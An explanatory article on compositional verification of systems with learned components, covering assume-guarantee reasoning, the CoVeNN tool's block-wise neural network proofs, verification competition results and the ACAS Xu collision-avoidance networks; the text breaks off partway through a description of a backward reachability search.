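# Compositional verification of systems with machine-learning components

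## How software is proved correct in parts, and what changes when a part is learned

Compositional verification is a way of proving that a large system behaves correctly by reasoning about its components one at a time. A component is anything with stated inputs and outputs, such as a sensor, a controller or a trained neural network. Engineers write down what each component may assume about its surroundings and what it must guarantee when those assumptions hold. They check each component alone, then show that the guarantees together imply the system-level property, a requirement on the whole system such as that an aircraft never leaves the taxiway. Computer scientists developed the method for programs, circuits and network protocols, whose components people design by hand. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have tried to extend it to systems in which at least one component is a model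 fitted to data by machine learning.

Compositional verification is a form of formal verification, which uses mathematical proof instead of trying inputs one by one. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes a verifier as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a specification, which precisely states the property the system must have. All three must be in mathematical form before a proof can start. The verifier returns yes or no, and a no usually comes with a counterexample, a run of the system in which the property fails. The paper uses "formal verification" broadly, to include simulation guided by a formal specification, which can find violations but cannot prove that none exist.

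Checking a whole system at once tends to fail because there are too many states to check. Maier (2003), in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete*, describes this problem, known as state explosion, in which the combined system may have exponentially more states than any of its parts. Ten components with ten states each have a hundred states to check separately, but up to ten billion when combined.

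### Chaining steps through a shared condition

The basic unit of program proof is the Hoare triple, which the British computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced in 1969:

{P} C {Q}

C is a piece of program, and P and Q are conditions on the program's state. The triple means that if the precondition P holds before C runs, and C finishes, then the postcondition Q holds afterwards. (A program that never finishes satisfies every such triple, so proving that C finishes is a separate job.) Two triples that share a condition join into one:

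from {P} C {Q} and {Q} D {R}, conclude {P} C; D {R}

The proof about D assumes only that C establishes the middle condition Q. A programmer can therefore rewrite C from scratch without redoing that proof, as long as the new version still establishes Q.

A water tank makes a small example. It has a heater, a thermometer and a controller. The thermometer errs by at most 2 degrees. The controller switches the heating off whenever the reading is 75 or more. Heating adds at most 1 degree a step, and with the heating off the temperature never rises. The tank starts below 78 degrees and has to stay below 78. Write t for the true temperature and r for the reading, and split each step into reading, deciding and heating, where t changes only during heating. Three triples then describe one step:

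- {t < 78} read {t < 78, and r is within 2 of t}
- {t < 78, and r is within 2 of t} decide {heating off and t < 78, or heating on and t < 77}
- {heating off and t < 78, or heating on and t < 77} heat {t < 78}

The main step in the argument is the triple for deciding, which has two cases. If r is 75 or more, the heating goes off and t is still below 78. If r is below 75, the heating may be on, but t is at most 2 degrees above r, so t is below 77. The triple for heating then follows by arithmetic, because a temperature below 78 does not rise with the heating off, and a temperature below 77 rises by at most 1 degree with it on. Chaining all three triples gives {t < 78} step {t < 78}. The condition is the same before and after the step, so the tank stays below 78 however many times the step repeats.

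A condition of this kind is called an inductive invariant. Dardik and Kang (2025) give three requirements for one in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*: it holds in every starting state, every step from a state where it holds leads to another state where it holds, and it implies the safety property. The invariant and the safety property are the same in the tank example, but in real protocols the invariant is often a much longer formula, and finding it is most of the work.

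Robert Floyd had published a similar system to Hoare's, for flowcharts, in 1967. Hoare's version covered a small class of programs with loops, and *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic* (2019) traces how he soon extended it to local variables and recursive procedures. Programs that run concurrently and share variables were harder to verify, because one program can falsify a condition that another's proof depends on. In her 1975 thesis at Cornell under David Gries, Susan Owicki added a check that no statement of one process falsifies any condition in the proof of the other. That check needs the proofs of both processes at once, so it loses the main benefit of composition, which is that each part can be verified separately. Cliff Jones restored separate verification in 1981 by including in each process's specification how much interference it must tolerate from other processes and how much it may cause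 them.

### The assume-guarantee rule

Assume-guarantee reasoning applies the same idea to components of any kind. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, give the simplest rule. Let M₁ be one component and M₂ the rest of the system, let P now stand for the property wanted of the whole, and let A be an assumption about M₂:

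- M₁ satisfies P under the assumption A.
- M₂ satisfies A.
- Therefore M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P.

In the tank, M₁ is the controller with the heater and the water, M₂ is the thermometer, A is "the reading is always within 2 degrees", and P is "the temperature is always below 78". The proof above shows that M₁ satisfies P under A, because its only assumption about the thermometer is A. The thermometer's manufacturer can check whether the thermometer satisfies A without seeing the tank.

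A rule is sound if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are, and a verification method is sound if every property it proves holds under its stated assumptions. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) gives a short proof that this rule is sound for communicating programs. Suppose both premises hold but some run of the combined system violates P. Because M₂ satisfies A, A allows M₂'s part of that run. M₁ could therefore produce the same violation when combined with A, which contradicts the premise about M₁. The rule is also complete, meaning that whenever the combined system satisfies P, some A satisfies both premises, because M₂ itself can serve as A. Using M₂ as the assumption saves no work, however. A useful assumption is much simpler than M₂ but still sufficient for the proof. Păsăreanu and colleagues call finding one a typically difficult manual process, although algorithms have begun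 to help.

"Within 2 degrees" is an over-approximation of the thermometer, a simpler description that includes every behaviour of the real component and possibly more. The real thermometer may always read 0.3 degrees high, but the assumption also permits one that reads 2 degrees high at one step and 2 degrees low at the next. A proof that covers all these behaviours also covers the real ones, so over-approximation preserves soundness. However, it can cause false alarms. Had the engineer described the heater as adding at most 2 degrees a step, the proof would have failed, because 77 plus 2 exceeds 78, even if the real tank never came near 78.

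### When two components rely on each other

Real thermometers are accurate only over some range. Suppose this one is accurate to within 2 degrees as long as the tank is below 100 degrees. The controller now relies on the thermometer to keep the tank cool, but the thermometer is guaranteed to be accurate only if the controller does so. The proof for each part therefore assumes that the other works correctly. Circular reasoning like this is sometimes valid and sometimes invalid, and it is easy to miss the difference.

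Maier refutes the unrestricted circular rule with a short counterexample. Under this rule, if M₁ guarantees p assuming q, and M₂ guarantees q assuming p, then M₁ and M₂ together guarantee both. If p and q are the same property and M₁ and M₂ can do anything at all, each premise becomes "if p, then p", which is always true. The rule would then imply that two unconstrained components satisfy p, which is false for any p worth proving.

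*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives an example with two one-line programs. One repeatedly copies the variable d into c, and the other repeatedly copies c into d. Both variables start at 0. If d is always 0, the first program keeps c at 0, and if c is always 0, the second keeps d at 0. The circular argument that both variables are therefore always 0 gives the right answer. The same form of argument fails for the property "eventually equals 1". If d eventually becomes 1 and stays there, the first program copies the 1 into c, and the second program gives the matching guarantee for d, but both variables stay at 0 forever.

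Circular reasoning works for "always 0" because that property can fail only at a particular instant. Whichever program failed first would have broken its guarantee while its assumption still held, which its specification rules out. "Eventually 1" has no instant of failure, so the same argument doesn't apply. A property that can fail only at a definite instant is called a safety property, and circular reasoning is easiest when the assumptions are of this type. To repair the reasoning, Abadi and Lamport adopted a stronger specification, in which a component's guarantee must stay true at least one step longer than its assumption. The tank meets this condition. The temperature is below 78 now, so the reading is accurate now, so the temperature will be below 78 at the next step. Each step depends only on earlier ones, so the argument isn't circular.

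Maier's main theorem limits such repairs. Every sound circular rule needs a side condition to exclude the cases where circular reasoning fails. Maier proves that if one can check this condition without considering both components at once, the rule cannot be complete, meaning that there are correct systems it cannot prove correct.

### Contracts, replacement parts and monitors

A contract is a pair (A, G), where A is an assumption about a component's environment and G is what the component guarantees. Under the standard definition, which *Pacti* (2023) sets out, a component implements the contract if it satisfies G in every environment that meets A. The contract requires nothing of the component in other environments. The thermometer's contract is "if the tank is between 0 and 100 degrees, the reading is within 2 degrees".

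A contract refines another, and can replace it, if it assumes less and guarantees more, as *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems* (2020) puts it informally. A thermometer accurate to 1 degree between 0 and 150 refines the original contract, so an engineer can install it without redoing the proof. A thermometer accurate to 2.5 degrees does not, because at a true 77.4 it could read 74.9, the heating would stay on, and the tank could reach 78.4. A thermometer accurate to half a degree, but only up to 70, does not refine it either. Engineers can refine a system contract in steps, first into contracts for subsystems and then into contracts for single components. If every component meets its own contract, the system meets the system contract. *Behavioural assume-guarantee contracts for linear dynamical systems* (2021) identifies independent design as the practical benefit, since separate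 teams can build to separate contracts.

Some evidence suggests that dividing a proof into parts helps with hand-written systems. Dardik and Kang gave each component of a protocol its own contract and its own local invariant, and by construction the local invariants together form an invariant for the whole protocol. They tried the technique on Two Phase Commit, a classic procedure by which database servers agree to commit or abort a transaction, and on an industrial protocol used at the database company MongoDB. They report that no existing automatic tool can find an invariant for the MongoDB protocol, but that they found one semi-automatically with their method. They claim only that dividing the problem can be more efficient, and two case studies do not establish a general speed-up.

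Contracts are also useful after design time. A runtime monitor is code that checks a condition while the system runs and reports or blocks violations. In the tank, the temperature rises by at most 1 degree a step and each of two successive readings may be off by 2, so the reading can rise by at most 5 degrees in one step. If the monitor detects a rise of 6, either the thermometer has violated its contract or the model of the heater is wrong, and the monitor can cut the power. But it can't detect a thermometer stuck at 70, because the reading never rises, so the tank can boil without triggering the monitor.

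### Replacing the thermometer with a learned estimator

In another version of the system, a camera pointed at the tank replaces the thermometer, and a neural network trained on photographs with known temperatures estimates t from each image. The network is a perception component, the part of a system that turns sensor data into estimates of the state of the world. On a test set of 10,000 images, its estimate is within 2 degrees of the true temperature for 99% of them.

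The premise about the controller, that the tank stays below 78 if the estimate is always within 2 degrees, still holds. The premise that M₂ satisfies A no longer holds, because A requires an accurate estimate at every step and the test showed accurate estimates only on most of a particular set of photographs. The Hoare triple for reading is no longer true, and without it "r is below 75" no longer implies "t is below 77". If the network misreads a single image and outputs 74 when the true temperature is 77.5, the heating stays on and the tank may reach 78.5.

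A 99% test score does not show that the tank is safe 99% of the time, because the score does not depend on which temperatures the network misjudges. Suppose the test images were spread evenly between 20 and 90 degrees. About 143 of them would fall between 77 and 78, the band in which an estimate that is too low by more than 2 degrees can push the tank over the limit. The network could misjudge 100 of those 143, about 70%, and still score 99% overall. Another network with the same score might make all its errors at 30 degrees, where they are harmless. Even if errors occurred randomly and independently, with a 1% chance at each step, the chance of getting through a hundred steps without one would be about 37%.

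### Specifications, data and feedback

The tank is a relatively easy case because its perception component outputs a temperature, and "within 2 degrees" is a precise requirement on that number. But the requirement has to hold for "all images of the tank", and nobody can define that set, which includes images with steam, glare and dirty lenses. For a component that picks out pedestrians in traffic, even the requirement on the output is hard to define. Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification of such a module could be, and suggest that formally specifying it may be unnecessary. They would instead specify the system's end-to-end behaviour. For example, "keep a minimum distance from every object" is easy to state and doesn't refer to images.

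One can then work backwards from the system to the component. The tank's proof needs only an estimate of at least 75 whenever the true temperature is between 77 and 78, not two-sided accuracy. An estimator that reads 10 degrees high still meets this condition, though it leaves the water lukewarm. Seshia and his co-authors recommend searching for such assumptions, ideally the weakest that suffice, and choosing ones that the system can monitor as it runs. These two goals conflict. The tank's condition is weak, but checking it at run time requires a second source for the true temperature, in addition to the camera that was meant to provide it.

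Păsăreanu and colleagues try to extract a contract from the training data. Their example is a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light is red. The braking system and vehicle have an ordinary contract, which guarantees that the speed reaches zero in time if the incoming signal is "red". For the network that classifies camera images, they group training images that lie close together and share a label, and treat each group as a ball with a centre and a radius. A solver then tries to prove that the network gives every image in the ball the same label as the centre. The balls for which the proof succeeds become the network's contract, and runtime guards would send the car into a fail-safe response for images outside them. A camera image of 1000 by 600 pixels has 256 to the power 1,800,000 possible values, so very many images will be outside. Inside a ball, the solver proves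 only that the network's label is constant. They hypothesize that every image in the ball really shows a red light, based on how densely the training examples cluster.

A more cautious engineer might over-approximate the network as "may output anything". For the tank, this is sound but useless, because the proof fails if the estimator may read 20 degrees when the water is boiling. Seshia and his co-authors describe the same problem in modelling the environment. For rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables, and a model broad enough to cover every possibility would produce so many spurious failures that verification would have no practical use.

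The statement to be proved therefore has to refer to the data. In her article *Trustworthy AI*, the computer scientist Jeannette Wing writes the traditional task as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that the system M satisfies the property P in environment E. For a learned model she proposes D, M ⊨ P, where D describes the data, including unseen data. A traditional P ranges over all inputs, but Wing thinks a learned model's P should range over data distributions, and only some of them, because nobody builds a model to work on every distribution. She leaves open which distributions to include and how anyone could trust D, since it may rest on the same assumptions used to build the model. She notes that E and P always had to be trusted too, and suggests validating D by separate statistical means, or starting with a description small enough for a person to inspect and then refining it.

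Suppose someone does establish a guarantee for the tank's network on a well-described distribution, and six months later the operator retrains the network on new photographs. Seshia and his co-authors point out that verification must either allow for future changes in the learner or be repeated as the system changes. Contracts reduce how much must be repeated, because the proof about the controller depends only on A and remains valid after retraining. But the evidence that the network satisfies A must be gathered again from scratch. Even a higher average score cannot show that the new network refines the old one, because a network that is right on 99.5% of test images may fail on images that its 99% predecessor handled.

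Feedback makes D even harder to choose. The tank is a closed loop, a system whose outputs change the world and so change its own later inputs. When the controller works, it holds the water near its threshold, so most of the images that the network meets in service fall within a few degrees that the test set barely covered. When the network reads too low, the heating stays on and the water gets hotter than in any training photograph. The network may then read too low again, because the new images are unlike those it learned from. A real thermometer avoids this problem because its accuracy at 77 degrees does not depend on what it reported a minute earlier. Since the network's outputs affect which images it receives later, a distribution that an engineer fixes before the system runs may be wrong once it is running.

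These obstacles explain why the two research programmes treat composition as both necessary and unsolved. It is necessary because of the size of the systems. Păsăreanu and colleagues judge that the combined model of an autonomous vehicle would probably be intractable even without the learned parts. Yet every assume-guarantee rule requires component specifications, which perception components lack. Seshia and colleagues wrote in 2017 that theories of compositional design existed for digital circuits and embedded systems but not yet for AI-based systems. Wing asks how a property verified for one component "lifts" to the system, and which properties are global and cannot be decomposed. Her list of properties to verify includes fairness and robustness, and neither has an obvious rule for inferring that the system has the property from the fact that its components do. Student notes from her June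 2025 lecture on the same theme still listed compositional properties as a need (Wing, 2025). Work on the rules continues, and *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) extends circular assume-guarantee reasoning to components that behave probabilistically.

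## A neural network verified in blocks of layers

Composition is a natural approach to try on a single trained network because its layers run one after another, like the steps of a program. Proving a property of a network means showing that every input in a stated region (the precondition) produces an output in an allowed set (the postcondition). In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025) cut a network into blocks of layers, prove a triple of precondition, block and postcondition for each one, and chain the triples together.

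Researchers most often try to prove local robustness. A network that labels a photograph x "frog" is locally robust at x if it also labels as "frog" every image whose pixel values each differ from those of x by at most a small number ε. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, an image consists of 3,072 values. If each value may stay the same or move one brightness step up or down, there are 3 to the power 3,072 such images, a number with more than 1,400 digits, which is far too many to test one by one.

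### Bounding the output

Each neuron in a network computes a weighted sum of the values from the layer before, adds a constant, and passes the result through a simple function. The most common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

For the frog, let f(x) be the score that the network gives "frog" minus the score it gives a rival class. If f stays above 0 over the whole region, for each of the nine rivals, the network is robust there. The ReLUs make the exact minimum of f expensive to find, so verifiers compute a lower bound instead, a number that f provably never goes below. If the lower bound is above 0, the proof is complete. The simplest way to get one is to push intervals through the network:

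1. Start with an interval for each input, such as a pixel value plus or minus ε.
2. For each neuron in the next layer, compute the smallest and largest possible weighted sum. For the smallest sum, inputs with positive weights take the lower ends of their intervals and inputs with negative weights take the upper ends. The largest sum uses the opposite ends.
3. Apply ReLU to both ends of the result.
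4. Repeat, layer by layer, up to the output.

This procedure is a form of bound propagation. The leading tools use a more precise version, which bounds each neuron by linear functions of earlier values and so tracks how neurons vary together. This version is exact for a neuron whose weighted sum never changes sign over the region, because ReLU is then a straight line. When the sum can take either sign, the tool encloses the bend in ReLU between two straight lines, and the gap between them loosens the bound.

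A lower bound below 0 means that either the property is false or the bound is too loose. Branch-and-bound splits the problem in two to find out which. The tool either halves the range of one input, or picks a neuron and treats "its sum is positive" and "its sum is negative" as separate cases. It bounds each case again, drops those whose lower bound is now above 0, and splits the rest further. It stops when no cases remain, when it finds an input that violates the property, or when time runs out. Each round of splitting can double the number of cases, so 30 undecided neurons may produce about a billion.

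Much current work therefore tries to reduce the number of cases. *CLIP-and-Verify* (Zhou et al., 2025) cuts away parts of the input or neuron space, which removed up to 96% of the subproblems in some instances. Davis et al. (2026) look ahead at the effect of a split before choosing it, and report consistent speedups in two verifiers.

Both techniques still need a first pass over the whole network, and on a deep network the verifier can run out of memory during that pass. The fast tools run on graphics processors (GPUs), which usually have less memory than the computers they are installed in. One of the smaller test networks in the paper by Duong and colleagues has 283,000 neurons in 20 layers, about 14,000 per layer. Bounding one such layer by linear functions of another can take 14,000 × 14,000 coefficients, which occupy about 0.8 gigabytes at four bytes each, and a verifier needs bounds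 for many layers.

Duong and colleagues measured where two leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, reach this limit. They used a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory and a series of ResNets, networks built from repeated blocks in which a shortcut path runs beside the main layers. Both tools finished on networks of up to nine blocks. With twelve or more, both ran out of memory on all ten properties tried. When the researchers moved failed runs to the CPU, either the operating system killed them or a single pass took more than half an hour.

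### What a cut loses

Cutting the network saves memory, because the verifier holds only one part at a time. It also discards information, as a network with one input and two hidden neurons shows. Let x lie between 0 and 1, and let

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(1 − x), y = h₁ + h₂.

Neither sum inside the ReLUs is ever negative here, so h₁ = x and h₂ = 1 − x, and y is always 1. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y is at most 1.5. Linear bounds on the uncut network prove this immediately, because x and −x cancel.

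If we split the network after the first layer and verify the second part using only an interval for each neuron, the proof fails. Both h₁ and h₂ lie in [0, 1], so the tightest bound we can derive for y is [0, 2]. Each interval is exact, but together they omit the fact that one value falls as the other rises. They therefore allow h₁ and h₂ to equal 1 at the same time, which the first layer can never produce.

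Splitting the input range recovers enough of that relation to prove the property. For x in [0, 0.5], h₁ is in [0, 0.5] and h₂ is in [0.5, 1], so y is at most 1.5. For x in [0.5, 1], the two intervals swap and the bound is again 1.5. The halves cover every input, so the property holds. Tighter properties need more pieces. With k equal pieces the upper bound is 1 + 1/k, so proving "at most 1.2" takes five pieces, and no finite number of pieces is enough to prove "at most 1". Splitting takes little computation with one input, but halving the range of each of the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image would produce 2 to the power 3,072 pieces.

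### How CoVeNN chains the blocks

Duong and colleagues' tool, CoVeNN, runs an existing verifier on one block of layers at a time. It automatically chooses where to cut the network, favouring the inputs of layers, because existing verifiers handle the resulting blocks well, and places where few values cross, because each crossing value adds a dimension to the assumption. It also favours late cuts, which make the assumption less imprecise, and blocks as large as the verifier can manage, so that few are needed. Three blocks were enough for a network of 110 layers.

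CoVeNN then works forward through the blocks. The verifier computes an interval for every value that leaves the first block, given the original input region. These intervals serve as the first block's guarantee and the next block's assumption. If the intervals after the last block satisfy the postcondition, the proof is complete, but they are usually too wide to satisfy it.

To tighten them, CoVeNN guesses narrower intervals and has the verifier check the guesses. It first searches for inputs that push each crossing value as low and as high as possible, following gradients as in training. The search may miss the true extremes, so CoVeNN guesses a range somewhere between the one it found and the one already proved. If L_over is the proved lower bound and L_sample is the lowest value found, the guess is

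L_sample − F × (L_sample − L_over),

where F is a number between 0 and 1 that the user sets. Upper bounds work the same way. Only the P values with the widest intervals get this treatment in each round, because every guess costs verification time.

A failed guess is still useful, as a small example in the slides by Duong and colleagues shows. Two values cross the cut, and the verifier's initial intervals for them, [−5, 5] and [−10, 10], are too wide for the second block's proof. The search finds values only in [−2, 2] and [−4, 4], and CoVeNN guesses [−3, 3] and [−5, 5]. The verifier cannot prove that the first value is at least −3, but it does prove that the value is at most 1 below that, so it is at least −4. Correcting all four ends in this way gives [−4, 4] and [−7, 7]. The first block's outputs provably stay within these intervals, which are narrow enough for the second block's proof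 to succeed.

The proofs for the blocks combine into a proof for the whole network by the rule that joins two Hoare triples, because each later block's proof assumes only the intervals proved for the block before it. Values flow only forward, so the reasoning is never circular. The search for extreme values cannot make the proof unsound, because CoVeNN uses only bounds that the verifier has proved.

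However, CoVeNN returns only "proved" or "unknown", never "false", because a violation found in the second block may start from values that the first block never produces, like h₁ = h₂ = 1 above. Its refinement can tighten loose intervals, but it can't restore a relation between values that intervals can't express. In the network with two hidden neurons, [0, 1] is already the exact range of both, so if CoVeNN made that cut, its refinement could not prove that y is at most 1.5. It would need a different cut.

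### What CoVeNN proved

Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on seven networks trained on CIFAR-10, with 20 properties each. Four were ResNets that classify images, and their properties were local robustness around particular photographs. The other three were variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image through a narrow middle layer and rebuild it. Their properties required every pixel of the rebuilt image to stay within a fixed distance of the original under small changes to the input. Each problem had a limit of one hour or four rounds of refinement on the 24-gigabyte GPU. The table gives the number of properties proved, with NeuralSAT as CoVeNN's underlying verifier.

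| Network | Layers | Neurons | Parameters | α,β-CROWN alone | NeuralSAT alone | CoVeNN, no refinement | CoVeNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE_BASE | 20 | 43,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| VAE_WIDE | 20 | 86,000 | 39,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| VAE_DEEP | 28 | 44,000 | 15,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| RESNET6 | 20 | 283,000 | 113,000 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| RESNET12 | 38 | 627,000 | 230,000 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
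| RESNET18 | 56 | 700,000 | 348,000 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| RESNET36 | 110 | 1,032,000 | 706,000 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Total of 140 | | | | 11 | 14 | 45 | 95 |

The "nearly 7 times" in the paper's abstract is the ratio of 95 to 14. It depends heavily on the choice of networks. The researchers looked for problems that existing tools could not solve, and on five of the seven networks both standalone verifiers proved nothing. On RESNET6, which fits in memory, CoVeNN did not split the network and proved exactly what NeuralSAT proved alone. The results are good evidence that composition helps once a network no longer fits on the GPU, but they give no reason to expect a sevenfold gain elsewhere.

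Refinement added 50 proofs, all on the autoencoders and RESNET18. On RESNET12 and RESNET36, the rough intervals either sufficed or could not be tightened enough within the limits. Tightening more values per round did not always yield more proofs. CoVeNN proved 83 properties with 64 values per round and 95 with 128, but only 91 or 92 with 256, because checking so many guesses used up the hour.

CoVeNN left 45 properties undecided, and no tool in the study could decide 42 of those. The worst case was VAE_DEEP, where refinement timed out on 15 of 20 properties. Nobody found a counterexample to any of the 140 properties, so the undecided ones may be true or false. With α,β-CROWN as the underlying verifier, CoVeNN proved only 59 properties, none of them on VAE_WIDE. The researchers attribute this mainly to a layer type in the autoencoders that several of α,β-CROWN's optimisations do not support,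 and they acknowledge that they did not tune the tool as its developers would. CoVeNN belongs to the NeuralSAT project, so the comparison with NeuralSAT is more informative.

### How large verified networks are

The two baselines were strong. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks α,β-CROWN first and NeuralSAT second among seven tools. VNN-COMP is the field's annual contest, which runs every tool on the same networks and properties, using rented machines of equal cost. Its organisers conclude that the best tools are converging on GPU-based linear bound propagation combined with branch-and-bound. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) schedules the next edition's results for July 2026.

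VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, is the competition's largest network by parameter count (the number of learned values). It has 138 million parameters, far more than any network in the CoVeNN study, and α,β-CROWN proved 17 of its 18 properties and refuted the other. But VGG-16 has only 16 layers with weights, and some of the properties let only one pixel vary. RESNET36 has about 200 times fewer parameters but nearly seven times as many layers. Difficulty depends on depth, the number of undecided neurons and the size of the input region, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to what a verifier can handle.

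The type of layer matters too. The competition included two small vision transformers, which use the attention layers found in today's language models. They had two and three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and they classified only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved robustness for only 125 of 200 images, allowing 100 seconds per image and pixel changes of at most 1/255. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than two million times as many as the larger transformer.

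The competition does include a language benchmark, which Kaulen and colleagues describe, but the verifier checks only a small network that classifies a language model's output. The language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the small network, which has about 4,000 parameters, sorts these lists into two classes, for example by whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. For each sentence, the property covers the smallest box that contains the number lists of its paraphrases. α,β-CROWN proved 433 of these properties and refuted 647, but the box also contains points that match none of the paraphrases, so a refuting point need not correspond to any real sentence.

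All these proofs also rely on the verifier's code being correct, since CoVeNN's soundness theorem assumes a sound underlying verifier. The competition gives some reason for caution. One of its benchmarks consists of 50 false properties whose counterexamples are deliberately hard to find. α,β-CROWN refuted all 50, but NeuralSAT reported 12 as proved and CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, reported 18. These errors do not show that any of CoVeNN's 95 proofs is wrong.

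The organisers also found counterexamples that violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another, because the two machines round numbers differently. On a benchmark of 200 image-classification properties, a tool called NNV came first with 190 proofs when the organisers applied the violation test strictly. When they allowed a tolerance of one millionth, 19 of those proofs counted as errors and NNV came last. A longer-term goal, according to Kaulen and colleagues, is for tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

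### Robust and wrong

A verifier proves only the property it is given. Local robustness requires the network's answers near x to match its answer at x, but it does not require that answer to be correct. If the network labels a photograph of a truck "frog", a robustness proof around that photograph shows that the network also labels nearby images "frog". A network that answers "frog" to every image is locally robust around every input, for any ε.

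Researchers can require the correct label instead of the one the network gives, but then a person has to label each centre image, and the proof covers only images close to that one. Specifying the right answer over a whole range of inputs is easier when the inputs are measured quantities rather than pixels. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, take five such quantities as input.

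## The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, verified alone and in flight

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second it advises a drone either to carry on or to turn away from a nearby aircraft. Engineers proposed running it on 45 small neural networks, and an early prototype of these networks became one of the most popular test cases in neural network verification. In 2017 researchers proved that the prototype met many sensible requirements on its advice. In 2022 two other researchers showed that the prototype can steer a drone into a near mid-air collision, even with perfect sensors and flying. The results do not conflict, because nobody had shown that meeting the requirements would keep aircraft apart.

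### Why the networks exist

Seven quantities describe an encounter: the distance to the intruder (ρ), the direction to it (θ), its heading relative to the drone's (ψ), the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation (τ), and the previous advisory. The system chooses among five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

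The designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to each possible next state with a known probability and earns a reward or a penalty. From this model they computed a score for every advisory in every state and stored the scores in a table. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the table held 600 million numbers and took up more than 2 gigabytes, even after it had been thinned out 180-fold. Certified aircraft computers are old and have room for perhaps 120 megabytes, and replacing them is slow and expensive.

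A neural network trained to reproduce the scores needed only 2.4 megabytes, but running it took 50 times as long as looking up the scores in the table. Julian and his co-authors therefore trained 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of τ. Each network takes the other five quantities as input and outputs five scores. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had 1.45 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters and the table had 1.47. The researchers noted that simulation could not guarantee correct behaviour in every state, and suggested formal verification.

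### What Reluplex proved

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did this for the prototype's networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property. It represents the network as a set of linear equations plus a rule tying each ReLU's output to its input. It starts from values that may break some of these constraints and repairs them one at a time. After repairing the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into cases on that neuron, as branch-and-bound does. If every case ends in a contradiction, no violating input exists.

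Property 3 reads in full:

if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. The intruder is therefore less than 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and flying almost directly at the drone. In the prototype the lowest score wins, so the property requires the network to order a turn. Katz and colleagues checked ten such properties:

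| Property | Requirement | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| 2 | Same encounters: "clear of conflict" is not the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: turn | 42 | all proved |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly than the drone: turn | 42 | all proved |
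| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | proved |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timed out |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left: weak left or "clear of conflict" | 1 | refuted |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right: strong left | 1 | proved |
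| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved |

Reluplex proved 130 of the 171 property-network pairs, refuted 36 and timed out on five. Katz and colleagues report that the 35 failures of property 2 were acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The failure of property 8 was a real disagreement with the lookup table, and they say retraining would address it. They also warn that their implementation rounds numbers, so it does not strictly guarantee soundness.

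They did not claim to have shown that the drone avoids collisions, and named that as a problem for later work. Two of them, Julian and Kochenderfer, later called such properties "only sanity checks" in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019).

### Following the loop through time

Collision avoidance is a property of the closed loop, in which each advisory changes the drone's path and therefore the network's next input. Reachability analysis computes every state the loop can reach and checks whether any is forbidden.

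Julian and Kochenderfer did this forwards in time. They used network verifiers to find which advisories were possible in each small region of states, then computed where the aircraft could be one second later, and repeated. Their method over-approximates both the network and the flight, so its proofs cover the real system as long as the model of flight holds, but a collision it finds may be a false alarm. They proved the safety of HorizontalCAS, a simpler system they had built to resemble ACAS Xu, with the drone always flying at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185.

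Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from the collisions instead. They first changed the system slightly by rounding the state to a grid before the network sees it. Every state in a grid cell then gets the same advisory, so running the network once settles the whole cell and no network verifier is needed. The search runs as follows:

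1. Divide all near-collisions into small sets of states. A near-collision means that the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally, with no vertical separation left. The coarsest grid gave 1,267,200 sets, each with a definite last advisory.
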